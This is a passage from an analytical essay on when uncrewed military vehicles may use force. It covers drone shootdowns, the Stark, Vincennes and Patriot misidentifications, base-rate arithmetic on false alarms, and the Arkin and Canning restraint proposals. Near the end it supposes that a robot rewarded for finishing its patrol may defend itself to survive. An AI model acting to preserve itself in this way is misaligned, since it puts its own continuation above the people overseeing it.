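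She also gives two arguments that destroying such a vehicle could be serious enough to count as an armed attack. The Court left open the possibility, in the Oil Platforms case of 2003, that the mining of a single military vessel might justify self-defence. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, records its experts' agreement that a cyber operation causing significant damage to property could be an armed attack. Some of them thought that Stuxnet, a piece of malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had reached that level.

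These comparisons are helpful but not very close. The vessel in the Oil Platforms case was a frigate with sailors aboard, and the centrifuges were on Iranian soil. Neither shows how the law should treat property that is far from both its owner's people and its owner's territory, which is the new problem here.

Other lawyers doubted the American claim. Ashley Deeks and Scott Anderson wrote soon after the shootdown that most observers would think the United States could respond only with measures short of military force, and that the case for self-defence was weaker because no one could have died. Michael Schmitt thought Iran had clearly used force, but that it was unclear whether this was an armed attack, except on the American view. A United Nations expert on unlawful killings later called the label "armed attack" "questionable". America's allies mostly avoided the issue. Britain called for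 de-escalation and took no position on whether strikes would be lawful.

William Taft, a former legal adviser to the State Department, made a policy argument for a low threshold. He argued that if states must put up with small attacks until they become grave, the eventual response will be much larger. Christine Gray, a scholar of the law on the use of force, has questioned whether state practice supports this.

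The practical limits on self-defence may matter more than the label. Stamper expects diplomacy to resolve most isolated incidents, as it did with the glider, making force unnecessary. She suggests that a tribunal could award compensation for wrongly destroyed vehicles. Repeated attacks during talks would change that assessment. She also thinks Trump was wrong to judge proportionality by comparing the strikes with the drone, because the lawful comparison is with the continuing threat. But this comparison does little to justify the strikes, since Iran had explained its action by a supposed breach of its airspace, and it was not apparent that more attacks were coming. The killing of Soleimani raised a different problem, because it came six months after the most recent attack that the United States attributed directly to Iran.

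Stamper is more permissive about defence on the spot. She would let a vehicle under immediate threat use its own defensive weapons, perhaps only to shoot down an incoming missile, with warnings first if there is time. She would not allow anticipatory force to protect only a vehicle, unless the attack is imminent enough to satisfy a strict reading of Webster's Caroline formula. The loss of one machine, after all, is seldom irreparable. On this view, there is a fairly strong case for the patrol boat destroying a missile in flight, but a very narrow one for it shooting at the six people in the approaching craft before they fire.

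### What people do when they lose a drone

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has the best evidence that the absence of a crew affects decisions about retaliation. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he used a method he calls comparative wargaming, placing teams of national security professionals in a crisis in which another country shoots down their aircraft. Some teams lost a drone and others lost an aircraft with people in it. The rest of the crisis was the same, so a difference in the teams' decisions can reasonably be attributed to whether the aircraft had a crew. He checked the results with a survey experiment, in which respondents answer alone and no forceful colleague can sway them.

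*The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's account of a talk Lin-Greenberg gave at Boston University, reports that none of the teams that lost a drone in his games proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft did. Lin-Greenberg looked for both practical and emotional reasons behind these choices, and he calls the pattern "remote-controlled restraint". He had already written about the games in *Game of Drones*, published in January 2019, five months before Iran shot down the Global Hawk, so he was not fitting a theory to that event.

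The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) links the games to Trump's restraint over the Global Hawk. The match is good but imperfect. No team in the drone version approved strikes, whereas Trump reportedly approved them before changing his mind. His advisers and rivals could also have influenced him in ways that a game cannot reproduce. The players were American officers and officials, so their choices are good evidence about an American decision but weaker evidence about what Iran or China would do after losing a drone.

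For CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, researchers asked current and former operators and policymakers to discuss four hypothetical situations: a drone flying over Afghanistan with the government's permission; a drone supporting French troops in an African country such as Mali; a drone patrolling disputed airspace off China; and drones flying over Pakistan after Pakistan had threatened to fire on them. The study did not compare matched groups, so it was not an experiment, and what people say they would do is a rough guide to what they would do.

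Most participants began by saying that an attack on a drone would bring the same degree of retaliation as an attack on a crewed aircraft, in line with American policy. As they went into detail, they began to distinguish between the two, and generally agreed that a drone carries less risk and sends a less provocative signal. Some thought that drones gave leaders a "new rung" on the ladder of escalation, an option stronger than a protest but milder than sending a pilot. Officials' statements of the policy may therefore not be the best guide to what they would decide.

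Participants also largely agreed that a naval commander facing an approaching aircraft that might be hostile would be more likely to shoot if it had no pilot. A commander can try to scare a pilot away with a show of force, but a drone's operator is in no danger and may not see it, and certainly won't if the link is down. The lack of a crew may therefore make the other side more willing to fire, as well as making the owner slower to retaliate.

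### Whether restraint calmed the crisis

Lin-Greenberg's experiment starts with an aircraft already lost and measures how its owner responds. It does not cover what the attacker does next or whether more attacks follow, and we would need to know both to judge whether restraint calms a crisis.

The worry is that a drone nobody will fight over is a tempting target. Stamper quotes the remark that these machines "have no mothers", and she expects adversaries to attack them to test limits or send a political message at little risk. Her list of American incidents begins in 2012, when Iranian jets fired at a Predator in international airspace and missed. The United States took no known military action. The seizure of the glider followed in 2016. In June 2019 Iran fired a missile at a Reaper that was inspecting damage to oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, and missed by about a kilometre. The United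 States again made no known response, and later that month Iran hit the Global Hawk.

Stamper sees the incidents as growing more severe. The sequence fits the idea that each unanswered attack encouraged another, but it is weak evidence. The attacks on the Reaper and the Global Hawk differ mostly in whether the missile hit, so the second does not show that Iran had become bolder. American relations with Iran were also getting worse for other reasons, above all Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear agreement, so Iran might have fired in June 2019 whatever the United States had done in 2012. Four incidents involving two adversaries are also too few to show much of a trend.

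The aftermath of the Global Hawk's loss is also mixed evidence. Cancelling the strikes prevented an immediate exchange of fire, which was a major benefit. A month later, the United States said that the Boxer had destroyed an Iranian drone. Iran denied losing one and suggested that the Americans might have shot down their own. There was no death to avenge, and Iran could easily act as if nothing had happened. Restraint in June postponed the use of force against people, but the United States kept the loss of the Global Hawk as a grievance, citing it to help justify destroying the Iranian drone and later killing Soleimani.

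The other two incidents may have ended quietly for reasons that had little to do with the absence of crews. China gave the glider back, so there was soon nothing left to dispute. The Reaper went down during the war in Ukraine, when Washington and Moscow both had strong reasons to avoid a direct war with each other. Leaders who want to avoid war will show restraint and also do other things to keep the peace, so a peaceful outcome does not show that the restraint caused it.

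States have also shown restraint when crewed aircraft were attacked. CSIS points out that American and Soviet aircraft fired on each other many times during the Cold War. Some of these encounters killed people, but none led to a full-scale war, largely because neither government thought the other had deliberately decided to escalate.

CSIS also describes a drone incident that did escalate. On 10 February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and claimed that the drone was armed and on its way to attack. Israeli jets then bombed Iranian targets in Syria, including the base the drone had taken off from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 on its way home, though both pilots reached safety. In response, Israel attacked twelve more Syrian and Iranian targets. In CSIS's reading, Israel did not think the loss of one drone would hurt Iran enough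 to deter it.

This case does not directly contradict Lin-Greenberg, because Iran lost the drone and Israel, which had lost nothing, struck next. But it does show that a fight that starts with a drone can come to involve people. The crisis grew more dangerous once Israel sent pilots to punish the drone's owners.

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but make each one less likely to escalate. Leaders send drones on missions for which they would not risk a crew, which he calls a moral hazard. If he is right, whether drones lead to more escalation overall depends on the relative size of the two effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country flying crewed patrols loses five aircraft in a decade and that one loss in five leads to strikes. That gives one round of strikes. If the country loses twenty drones instead, and one loss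 in ten leads to strikes, there are two rounds. The true figures could easily favour drones. The war games estimate how a crew changes the response to one loss, but they do not by themselves show how many losses there will be.

### A robot that may defend itself

None of these vehicles shot back. In the talk for the Carnegie Council, Scharre asks what the owners of the Sea Hunter, an experimental American ship that can follow submarines with nobody aboard, want it to do if an enemy tries to board it. A person can decide if the communications link works, but if the enemy has jammed it, the navy either lets the boarders take a $20 million ship or gives the ship some way to defend itself. He thinks militaries will have to settle this in the software beforehand.

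Scharre has also warned that even a robot limited to self-defence may fire when its owners would not want it to, and the three incidents show why. Stamper treats seizure much like destruction, since both involve force. A glider that followed that principle and could hurt people might have injured the Chinese sailors who took it, to protect a device its owners got back within a week. If Scharre's account is right, those sailors were not acting on orders.

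The Reaper is a harder case because nobody fired at it. Dumping fuel and crossing in front of a drone is dangerous, but until the collision the Russian pilot might only have been trying to drive it away. If the drone had carried a missile and its software had classed the manoeuvre as an attack, it could have killed the pilot while Russia was at war nearby in Ukraine. American leaders would then have had to defend a decision that none of them had made. This could have happened even if the software had applied its rule correctly, because the rule could have been too crude for the circumstances.

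The decision over the Global Hawk was political and would have been hard to specify in advance. The president approved strikes and then cancelled them, based on the same facts about the drone. Engineers trying to program his wishes into a vehicle a month earlier would have struggled to know which decision to copy.

The owners' decision not to retaliate after losing these vehicles does not show that they wanted the vehicles to do nothing to prevent the loss. If the Global Hawk had been able to shoot down the missile, it would have saved $176 million without hurting anybody, and it is hard to imagine the Navy objecting. Scharre's warning applies mainly to force that may kill people. There is a moral case for accepting the loss of a machine rather than taking that risk, and a related political one. In Lin-Greenberg's games, it was the loss of a crew that made the teams want to strike back, and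 a robot that kills its attackers to save itself gives the other side the same reason to retaliate.

Accepting a loss also has drawbacks. Capture may be worse than destruction because the captor can examine the vehicle's sensors and codes, so the owners of a vehicle full of secret equipment might reasonably prefer that it sink.

Some of the danger comes from the other side not knowing what it is dealing with. CNAS proposes that the United States and China extend their existing agreements on encounters at sea and in the air to uncrewed craft. It also suggests standard signals for these craft, possible exclusion zones for armed ones, and a way to show that a vehicle's operators have lost control of it. Scenario exercises suggest that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when jamming is most likely. A lost-control signal on the patrol boat would warn an innocent captain to keep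 clear, but a boarding party would also learn from it that nobody ashore could stop them.

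## Judging an attack before it comes: the submarine B-59, the Stark, the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

If the patrol boat may fire before anyone has fired at it, some of its shots will be mistakes. The number will depend on how well it can tell an attack from an approach that only looks like one. There is little public evidence on how a vehicle cut off from its operators would do this, but crews have had to make the same judgement for decades, and their navies have investigated some of the errors closely. Software has also done most of the judging at least once, in the Patriot missile batteries that the United States took to Iraq in 2003.

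### A submarine out of contact

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola peninsula for Cuba, each carrying one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The Americans who hunted them later that month did not know about the warheads. To avoid a misunderstanding, the US Navy announced on 24 October that its ships would signal submarines to surface by dropping four or five "harmless explosive sound signals". The State Department passed this message on to Moscow, but the submarine commanders say they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents.

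By 27 October American ships had surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, whose batteries were almost flat. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, recalls in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that charges exploded right next to the hull, and that it felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The air was foul and men were fainting. After about four hours there was a stronger explosion, which may have been a hand grenade. The National Security Archive records that John Peterson, an officer on one of the destroyers, later said his crew had resented having only practice charges and had added grenades. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had failed to reach the General Staff. Orlov says Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, shouting that the war might already have started, then calmed down, consulted two other officers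 and surfaced.

One of those officers, Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, gave a different account in 1997. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis* says the worst moment came while the submarine was on the surface. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the men on it with searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells. For a few moments Savitsky could not see or give orders. When his sight came back, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov never mentions the nuclear torpedo. In an account published by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, says that Savitsky called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but that a signaller and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. In Ketov's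 account, Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

Ketov was not aboard, Orlov was not on the tower, and Arkhipov had reasons to protect the navy's reputation. In Ketov's account the order never reached the torpedo crew, so the popular version, which Leys repeats, may be too simple in saying that Arkhipov refused a consent that Soviet protocol required. But the accounts agree that the submarine had no reliable contact with its headquarters, that the Americans were not trying to sink it, and that their actions looked and sounded a lot like an attack.

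The written orders that Arkhipov quotes allowed B-59 to use its conventional weapons on command from Moscow, or "in case of an armed attack at the submarine". He asks whether cannon fire from a plane counts as an armed attack. A machine under the same orders that detected shells and explosions at that distance would very probably have treated them as an armed attack and fired. According to the 2012 publication, the commanders also had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. A machine under that rule should have held its fire, provided it could tell a hole from a leak. That was not easy on B-59, because worn-out seals on these submarines were already letting in water, Arkhipov says.

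Savitsky's blindness delayed him until somebody could get a better look, and so did the blocked stairway, if Ketov is right about it. These delays were useful, and software has none like them unless an engineer builds them in.

### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

In 1987 Iraq and Iran were at war and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. On the evening of 17 May an American frigate, the Stark, was on patrol in international waters when an Iraqi Mirage jet flew south. The 1987 investigation, which the US Navy (2018) released with parts blacked out, gives the rules of engagement then in force. American commanders did not intend to "absorb a first attack", and they were to challenge unidentified aircraft by radio and take further steps if nobody answered.

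The crew had known about the jet for about an hour. At 21:02, according to an analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, the jet's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later a sailor asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer running the operations room said, "No, wait." At 21:05 the jet turned towards the Stark from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody in the room noticed. It launched a missile at 21:07 and another at 21:08, about when the ship made its first radio call. Both missiles hit the Stark, which never fired, and 37 sailors died.

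The investigators found that the officers on watch had assumed the jet would fly "benignly by". They were wrong, but they had some grounds for the assumption. The U.S. Naval Institute analysis counts 330 such Iraqi missions in the previous nine months, which had struck 40 ships. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and neither Iraq nor Iran had ever attacked one. The Iraqi pilot apparently made a mistake too, which the officers could not have predicted by thinking about Iraq's interests. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reports that he felt sure his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships and that Iraq treated as hostile.

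Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded that the Stark could have defended itself without taking the first hit, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The ship carried a Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. On automatic it might have stopped one or both missiles, but they came in near the edge of its field of fire, and the gun had intermittently failed one of its tests.

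A machine allowed to fire on hostile intent could have fired before the Mirage launched its missiles, and it would have been right. By 21:05 the jet was flying toward the ship, was within the nominal 38-mile range of its missiles, and had locked on with its radar three minutes earlier. But if the machine's rule had required the radar lock and the approach at the same moment, it would have waited until the jet locked on again at about 21:08, when the first missile was already in the air. Nobody has published how many of the other Iraqi flights would also have met either version of the rule, so there is no way to say how many innocent pilots the earlier-firing version would have killed.

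Three days earlier another Mirage had approached the American destroyer Coontz. The crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so its weapons could aim at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The jet never turned towards the ship, and no one fired. Most of the mistakes made by the Stark's crew were failures to take steps like these, which an uninhabited vehicle could also take.

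The Stark had electronic equipment that could sound an alarm when it detected a missile's radar. The operator had switched the sound off because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him from his other work. We don't know whether it would have sounded on the night of the attack, but people who hear a lot of false alarms stop listening to them.

The US military revised its rules after the attack on the Stark, telling commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force shared with airlines. The ship was in the flight's path. Seven minutes after first detecting the airliner, the Vincennes fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard.

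The Vincennes's sensors had worked. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's tapes show an aircraft that climbed steadily, gave off no military radar signals and sent a type of identification signal that airliners use, though attackers can use it too. But early in the flight, an operator's set once picked up a second signal, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. It most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the approaching plane might be a commercial aircraft, but the rest of the team went on treating it as a fighter.

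In the last minute a petty officer kept reporting, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His own display would have shown it climbing. A psychiatrist and a physiologist the Navy sent to Bahrain thought this might be "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening misreads whatever doesn't fit. The captain's adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the screen in front of him. The captain, busy with the gunboats, had less than a minute to decide.

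A machine reading the same radar data would not have made the altitude error, and shouted reports could not have misled it. Whether this would have saved the passengers is uncertain, because two of the senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who headed American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that an attacker could have struck from the airliner's true height, and that an aircraft on that course that ignored repeated warnings remained a possible enemy whether or not anyone had called it an F-14. In his view, the captain therefore had to treat it as he would an F-14.

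If Crowe was right, better sensors would not have saved the people on Flight 655. His reasoning implies a rule that a ship in a fight may shoot at an unidentified aircraft that keeps approaching and doesn't answer. A machine following that rule would have fired on Flight 655 even if it had the correct altitude. It might have fired sooner than the captain did. His adviser wanted to shoot at 20 miles, but the captain held off because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter.

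### When the software was mostly in charge

Leys describes three occasions when Patriot batteries sent to Iraq to shoot down missiles mistook American or British jets for hostile targets. They shot down two, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that the Army had taught the crews to trust the software. The crews could overrule it, but according to a television investigation that Leys cites, they had only seconds to do so once the screen showed an incoming ballistic missile.

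So we don't have to guess what a machine following the rule would have done. It is harder to say what the crews added. Leys's earlier *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) argues that once a fight moves faster than people can react, a person supervising the machine is at best irrelevant and may be a danger. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to assume that the computer knows better. A crew with ten seconds, no independent view of the target and a habit of trusting the display is unlikely to catch the computer's mistakes.

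The Patriot batteries were defending against missiles when they killed pilots, which weakens the case for letting an uninhabited vehicle shoot only at missiles. The American directive on autonomy in weapons makes some allowance for this kind of defence, but the restriction protects people only as far as the software can tell a missile from a crewed aircraft.

### Why most of the alarms could be false

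Coalition aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles over Iraq, and harmless Iraqi jets far outnumbered hostile ones near American ships in 1987. When attacks are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, and people often get this simple arithmetic wrong.

Suppose vessels and aircraft approach the patrol boat 1,000 times, and five of these approaches are attacks. These figures, and those that follow, are illustrative and do not describe any real system. The boat's software for detecting hostile intent flags 95% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless approaches. On average, it flags 4.75 attacks (95% of 5) and 19.9 harmless approaches (2% of 995). If the boat fires whenever the software flags something, it fires about 25 times. About 20 of those shots are at innocent crews, and only about 19% are justified.

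If the boat waits for a hostile act, such as a missile launch, and this cuts its false-alarm rate to 0.01%, it still catches 4.75 attacks but wrongly flags only about 0.1 harmless approaches. About 98% of its shots are then justified.

| When the boat fires | Attacks per 1,000 approaches | Attacks it fires on | Harmless approaches it fires on | Share of shots justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On hostile intent | 5 | 4.75 | 19.9 | 19% |
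| After a hostile act | 5 | 4.75 | 0.1 | 98% |
| On hostile intent | 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The last row differs from the first only in that half of the approaches are attacks, as they might be in the middle of a war. The software is the same. A navy could therefore test it in wartime, find that its warnings of attack were nearly always right, and leave it switched on after a ceasefire, when most of its warnings would be wrong.

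Better software would help, but it would have to raise far fewer false alarms. If five in 1,000 approaches are attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%, or one harmless approach in 1,900, for 90% of the shots to be justified. It would also be hard to show that the software had reached that rate, because attacks on warships in peacetime are so rare that there are few real ones to test against, and exercises use friendly crews who are pretending.

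Losing the link is itself evidence of an attack, since an enemy may jam the boat before attacking it. Suppose jamming accompanies four of the five attacks but only 5% of the harmless approaches. The approaches made under jamming would then include 4 attacks and about 50 harmless ones. With the same software, about 79% of the shots fired under jamming would be justified, up from 19%. A designer should take jamming into account, but the calculation holds only if jamming does not make harmless vessels look more hostile, and it may well do so. A captain who cannot raise the boat by radio may come closer to see what is wrong with it, and if the other navy is jamming as part of an exercise, its ships will also be manoeuvring aggressively.

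The crew of the Vincennes made a similar adjustment without calculating it. They had heard that Iran might try something over the 4 July weekend, they knew that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, and they were already in a gunfight. These were good reasons to think an attack more likely than usual, but they also made the crew readier to believe a single stray signal.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether a share of 19% is high enough to justify opening fire depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that an approach is an attack, C the harm done by shooting at someone harmless, and V the value of what the shot would save. Assume that an attack always destroys a boat that holds its fire, and that firing always saves it.

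If the boat holds its fire, its owners lose V with probability p, so the expected cost is pV. If it fires, they pay C with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Firing is better when pV is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + V)

If the owners think that killing six innocent people is nine times as bad as losing the boat, C is nine times V and the threshold is 9/10, so the boat should fire only if it is more than 90% sure that it is under attack. With the software in the illustration, the probability of an attack after an ordinary alarm is 19% on average, far below the threshold, though the most blatant approaches would score higher. After a hostile act, an alarm raises the probability to 98%, which is above the threshold.

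When people are aboard, V rises and the threshold for firing falls. If the lives at risk on each side count equally, the threshold is 50%. The 19% alarm would justify firing only if V were more than about four times C, for instance if a ship with a large crew faced a small boat. So a warship's captain may reasonably fire on evidence that would be far too weak to justify firing in defence of an empty vehicle.

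C includes more than the harm to the people in the craft. In a crisis, a mistaken shot could also start a war, and that risk may be by far the largest part of C, whoever is legally responsible for the shot. If C is 99 times V, the threshold is 99%, and even the boat that waits for a hostile act falls short of the certainty needed to shoot at a crew.

The formula also leaves out the chance that firing will not save the vehicle, as happened when the Stinger fired by the Predator's crew fell short. If the shot works only half the time, V is halved in the formula, and the threshold in the example rises from 90% to about 95%. The boat also has more than two choices. It may be able to save itself without risking C by turning away, or by putting up a cloud of chaff as the Coontz was ready to do, so shooting has to be compared with those options too.

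The model's more serious omission is the harm of killing a real attacker. If that harm is A, the gain from a correct shot is V − A, and the threshold becomes C / (C + V − A). If A is as large as V, the threshold is 100% and no evidence is good enough. In the example C is nine times V, so an owner who values a real attacker's life at a ninth or more of an innocent person's should not shoot at the six people to save the boat, however certain the attack is.

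Many people would reject that and say that someone who starts an unprovoked attack loses most of his claim not to be harmed, so A is close to zero. Others might say that V is larger than it looks, because the boat carries secret equipment or because letting one boat go would invite attacks on others. These replies are reasonable, but they are claims about morality and policy that engineers can't settle by improving the sensors.

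Little of this applies if the boat shoots at a missile. A is zero, and a false alarm normally wastes only some ammunition, so the threshold is very low. The exception is the Patriot's mistake, in which a piloted plane is taken for a missile and C is as large as it would be for shooting at the craft.

### Sensors that somebody is trying to fool

The 2% in the illustration is an average over ordinary traffic. An enemy who wants the boat to shoot will look for whatever falls in that 2%, and once he has found it he can use it every time. The rate that engineers measured in testing is then of little use for predicting how often the boat will shoot.

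Leys gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radar signals by itself and dives into their source. Hamas has fired rockets from schools and hospitals to draw return fire. It could instead put a targeting radar on the roof of a school and let a Harpy strike first. This would suit Hamas better, because Israel could not claim to be responding to an attack. At sea, somebody could bolt a military radar to a fishing boat and send it towards an uninhabited vehicle. The deceiver could also be a third party that would gain from a war between the two states in a dispute.

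An attacker can also pose as an airliner. Crowe pointed out that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in a commercial air corridor if this confused his target, and that Iranian fighters threatening American ships in April 1988 had sent no identification signals. A rule against firing on anything that looked like an airliner would have saved Flight 655, but once Iran knew about the rule, its pilots would have known what to imitate.

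Staged evidence can also deceive a warship with a crew. But people can become suspicious of something that fits too well, and headquarters may know things that the ship does not, such as that a fishing boat left a naval base that morning. An uninhabited vehicle loses both safeguards when its link is jammed, and the enemy who can jam it is also best placed to stage something for the vehicle's sensors afterwards.

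A boat that waits for a hostile act before defending itself is harder to deceive. The deceiver has to fake a missile in flight, which is more difficult and more expensive than pointing a radar at the boat, and even then the boat may shoot down a decoy and harm nobody. The deception still succeeds if the boat fires back at whoever seems to have launched the missile.

This can also go wrong when nobody is lying. The model takes the chance of an attack as given, but the boat's own precautions can alarm the other side and raise that chance. If the approaching craft is also a robot, its software may respond to those precautions in milliseconds, and the boat's software may respond in turn. Leys compares this to two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other and pushed the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million. When he wrote in 2020, he knew of no military case. The closest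 of these incidents is B-59, where American signals nearly provoked an attack on the ships that sent them. According to Ketov, the danger passed when Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the submarine signalled back.

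## Proposals that a robot should accept the first hit

The captain of the Vincennes had to decide quickly, and he had a crew to protect. If a vehicle with nobody aboard waits too long, its owners lose a machine. Two American engineers have based proposals on this difference. Both would restrict when a robot may shoot or what it may shoot at, but neither would ban shooting altogether.

### A robot with no need to survive

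Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The first of his six reasons is that robots can act conservatively, because they "do not need to have self-preservation as a foremost drive, if at all". If a robot can't tell whether someone is a fighter or a farmer, it can hold its fire, and its commander can sacrifice it without reservation. A soldier in the same position has to weigh the risk of shooting a farmer against the risk of dying.

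Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, hold that robots need no such plea, and "can and should value civilian lives above their own continued existence". They think a lethal robot must have this priority to be ethical, but admit there is no guarantee that its makers will build it in. The robot could still kill civilians incidentally while attacking a legitimate target, subject to the same limits as a soldier. It could also defend soldiers who come under attack.

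To show how soldiers behave, Arkin cites a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General of soldiers and Marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Violations were more common among those who had lost a member of their team. These figures are good evidence that anger and grief affect conduct. But none of the findings he lists measures how often soldiers shot civilians in mistaken self-defence, which is the error that a robot indifferent to its own survival would avoid.

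Leaving out fear also doesn't make a robot better at identifying targets. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had no fear of death, and they still shot down two friendly jets. Even without a rule for self-preservation, a robot may protect itself if engineers give its software another goal that depends on survival. For example, a boat that scores points for finishing its patrol may defend itself because it can't finish if it sinks.

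Arkin is mainly concerned with cases where a target's identity is in doubt. The patrol boat's software may have identified the approaching craft correctly but be unable to determine what its crew intends. His reasoning still applies, since in both cases waiting puts only an uninhabited vehicle at risk. It applies less easily to a craft that has already opened fire, because there is then little doubt about its identity or intentions.

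The robot's response at that point would depend on its orders. The design by Arkin and colleagues has two sorts of constraint. Forbidding constraints, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, prohibit certain uses of lethal force. Obligating constraints, which come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission, specify when the robot must use lethal force. The robot fires only if an obligating constraint requires it to and no forbidding constraint prohibits it. Before the mission, the operator must read the justification for each obligating constraint and tick a box to accept it, which also means accepting responsibility for it.

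A robot built this way would not kill to save itself unless one person had written an obligation to do so and another had accepted it. That is a sensible default for a vehicle that may lose its link. The design lets a human override a constraint that forbids an action, but only while the link is working.

In a 2017 paper for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin judged that work on this kind of software was at a very early stage and that battlefield use was likely a decade or two away. One of the experiments he reviewed used two small humanoid robots to test a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank a robot's own survival below human safety and obedience. Those laws are stricter than Arkin's proposal, because a robot that followed them could never shoot at the six people in the craft, whatever they did to it.

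### Weapons as targets

In September 2003 engineers at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, met lawyers from the Navy and the office of the Secretary of Defense. John Canning recalls in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* (2009) that the engineers wanted to know what it would take to build armed robots that decide for themselves when to fire. They had invited the lawyers because they expected the law to be a major problem.

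Canning writes in the slides *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* that the military keeps an operator in charge of every decision to release a weapon, to avoid killing someone by accident. This requires at least one person for each armed vehicle, which he calls a "performance- and cost-killer" for anyone who wants to use large numbers of them.

Canning's solution is to let machines target other machines and "let men target men". A robot acting alone would look for weapons and destroy them. It would warn the people using a weapon before attacking it, so that they could abandon it, and might use non-lethal means to drive them away. A remote operator would take over for attacks on people. Canning wants adjustable autonomy so that the vehicle can switch between these modes. A vehicle without a link could not switch to operator control, so it could attack only weapons.

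The law does not require robots to target only weapons. Canning quotes a military lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who says that in many situations forces could legally target the gun, the person holding it, or both. Canning chooses to target only weapons, which he thinks would answer some of the political and legal objections to armed robots. He cites as precedents several weapons that already worked automatically, including the Phalanx gun, the Patriot, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, and the Captor mine, which released a torpedo at submarines. He compares their use to aiming at the bow or the arrow rather than the archer, though he accepts that people may still die as a secondary consequence.

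That concession matters a great deal at sea. The "bow" that an anti-ship missile destroys is a warship full of sailors, and the one that the Captor destroys is a submarine. Unlike a man on land, who can put down his rifle and walk away, a crew of six can't walk away from the craft that carries their gun. For the patrol boat, distinguishing the bow from the archer therefore protects almost nobody. The useful distinction is between the arrow and the bow, since the boat can destroy a missile in flight without hurting the people who launched it.

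Canning expects his robots to draw fire and lists ways to protect them: armour, spare components spread around the vehicle, electronic attack, and a system that shoots down rocket-propelled grenades. He also lists destroying the source of the fire, arguing that whoever is shooting has already shown hostile intent. His robot would therefore let the enemy shoot first but could shoot back. Since the source of gunfire usually includes a gunner, shooting back would endanger him even if the robot aimed only at his gun.

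### Killing to protect property

The moral case for restraint is that an empty vehicle has no life to save. A person may kill an attacker if there is no other way to save a life, but lethal force used only to protect the vehicle is defence of property, and most people think it is wrong to kill for that. This argument justifies Arkin's priorities. It also fits Canning's rule about shooting at weapons, although he bases that rule on safety, cost and politics. However, it counts against his willingness to return fire at a gun with people around it.

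The premise is strongest when the people at risk are bystanders, since hardly anyone would say that a robot is worth more than a nearby farmer. Extending it to people who choose to attack the robot takes further argument, because they could stop and are responsible for the danger they are in. But a car's owner generally may not shoot a thief who is driving it away, even though the thief could also stop and is also responsible for the danger he is in.

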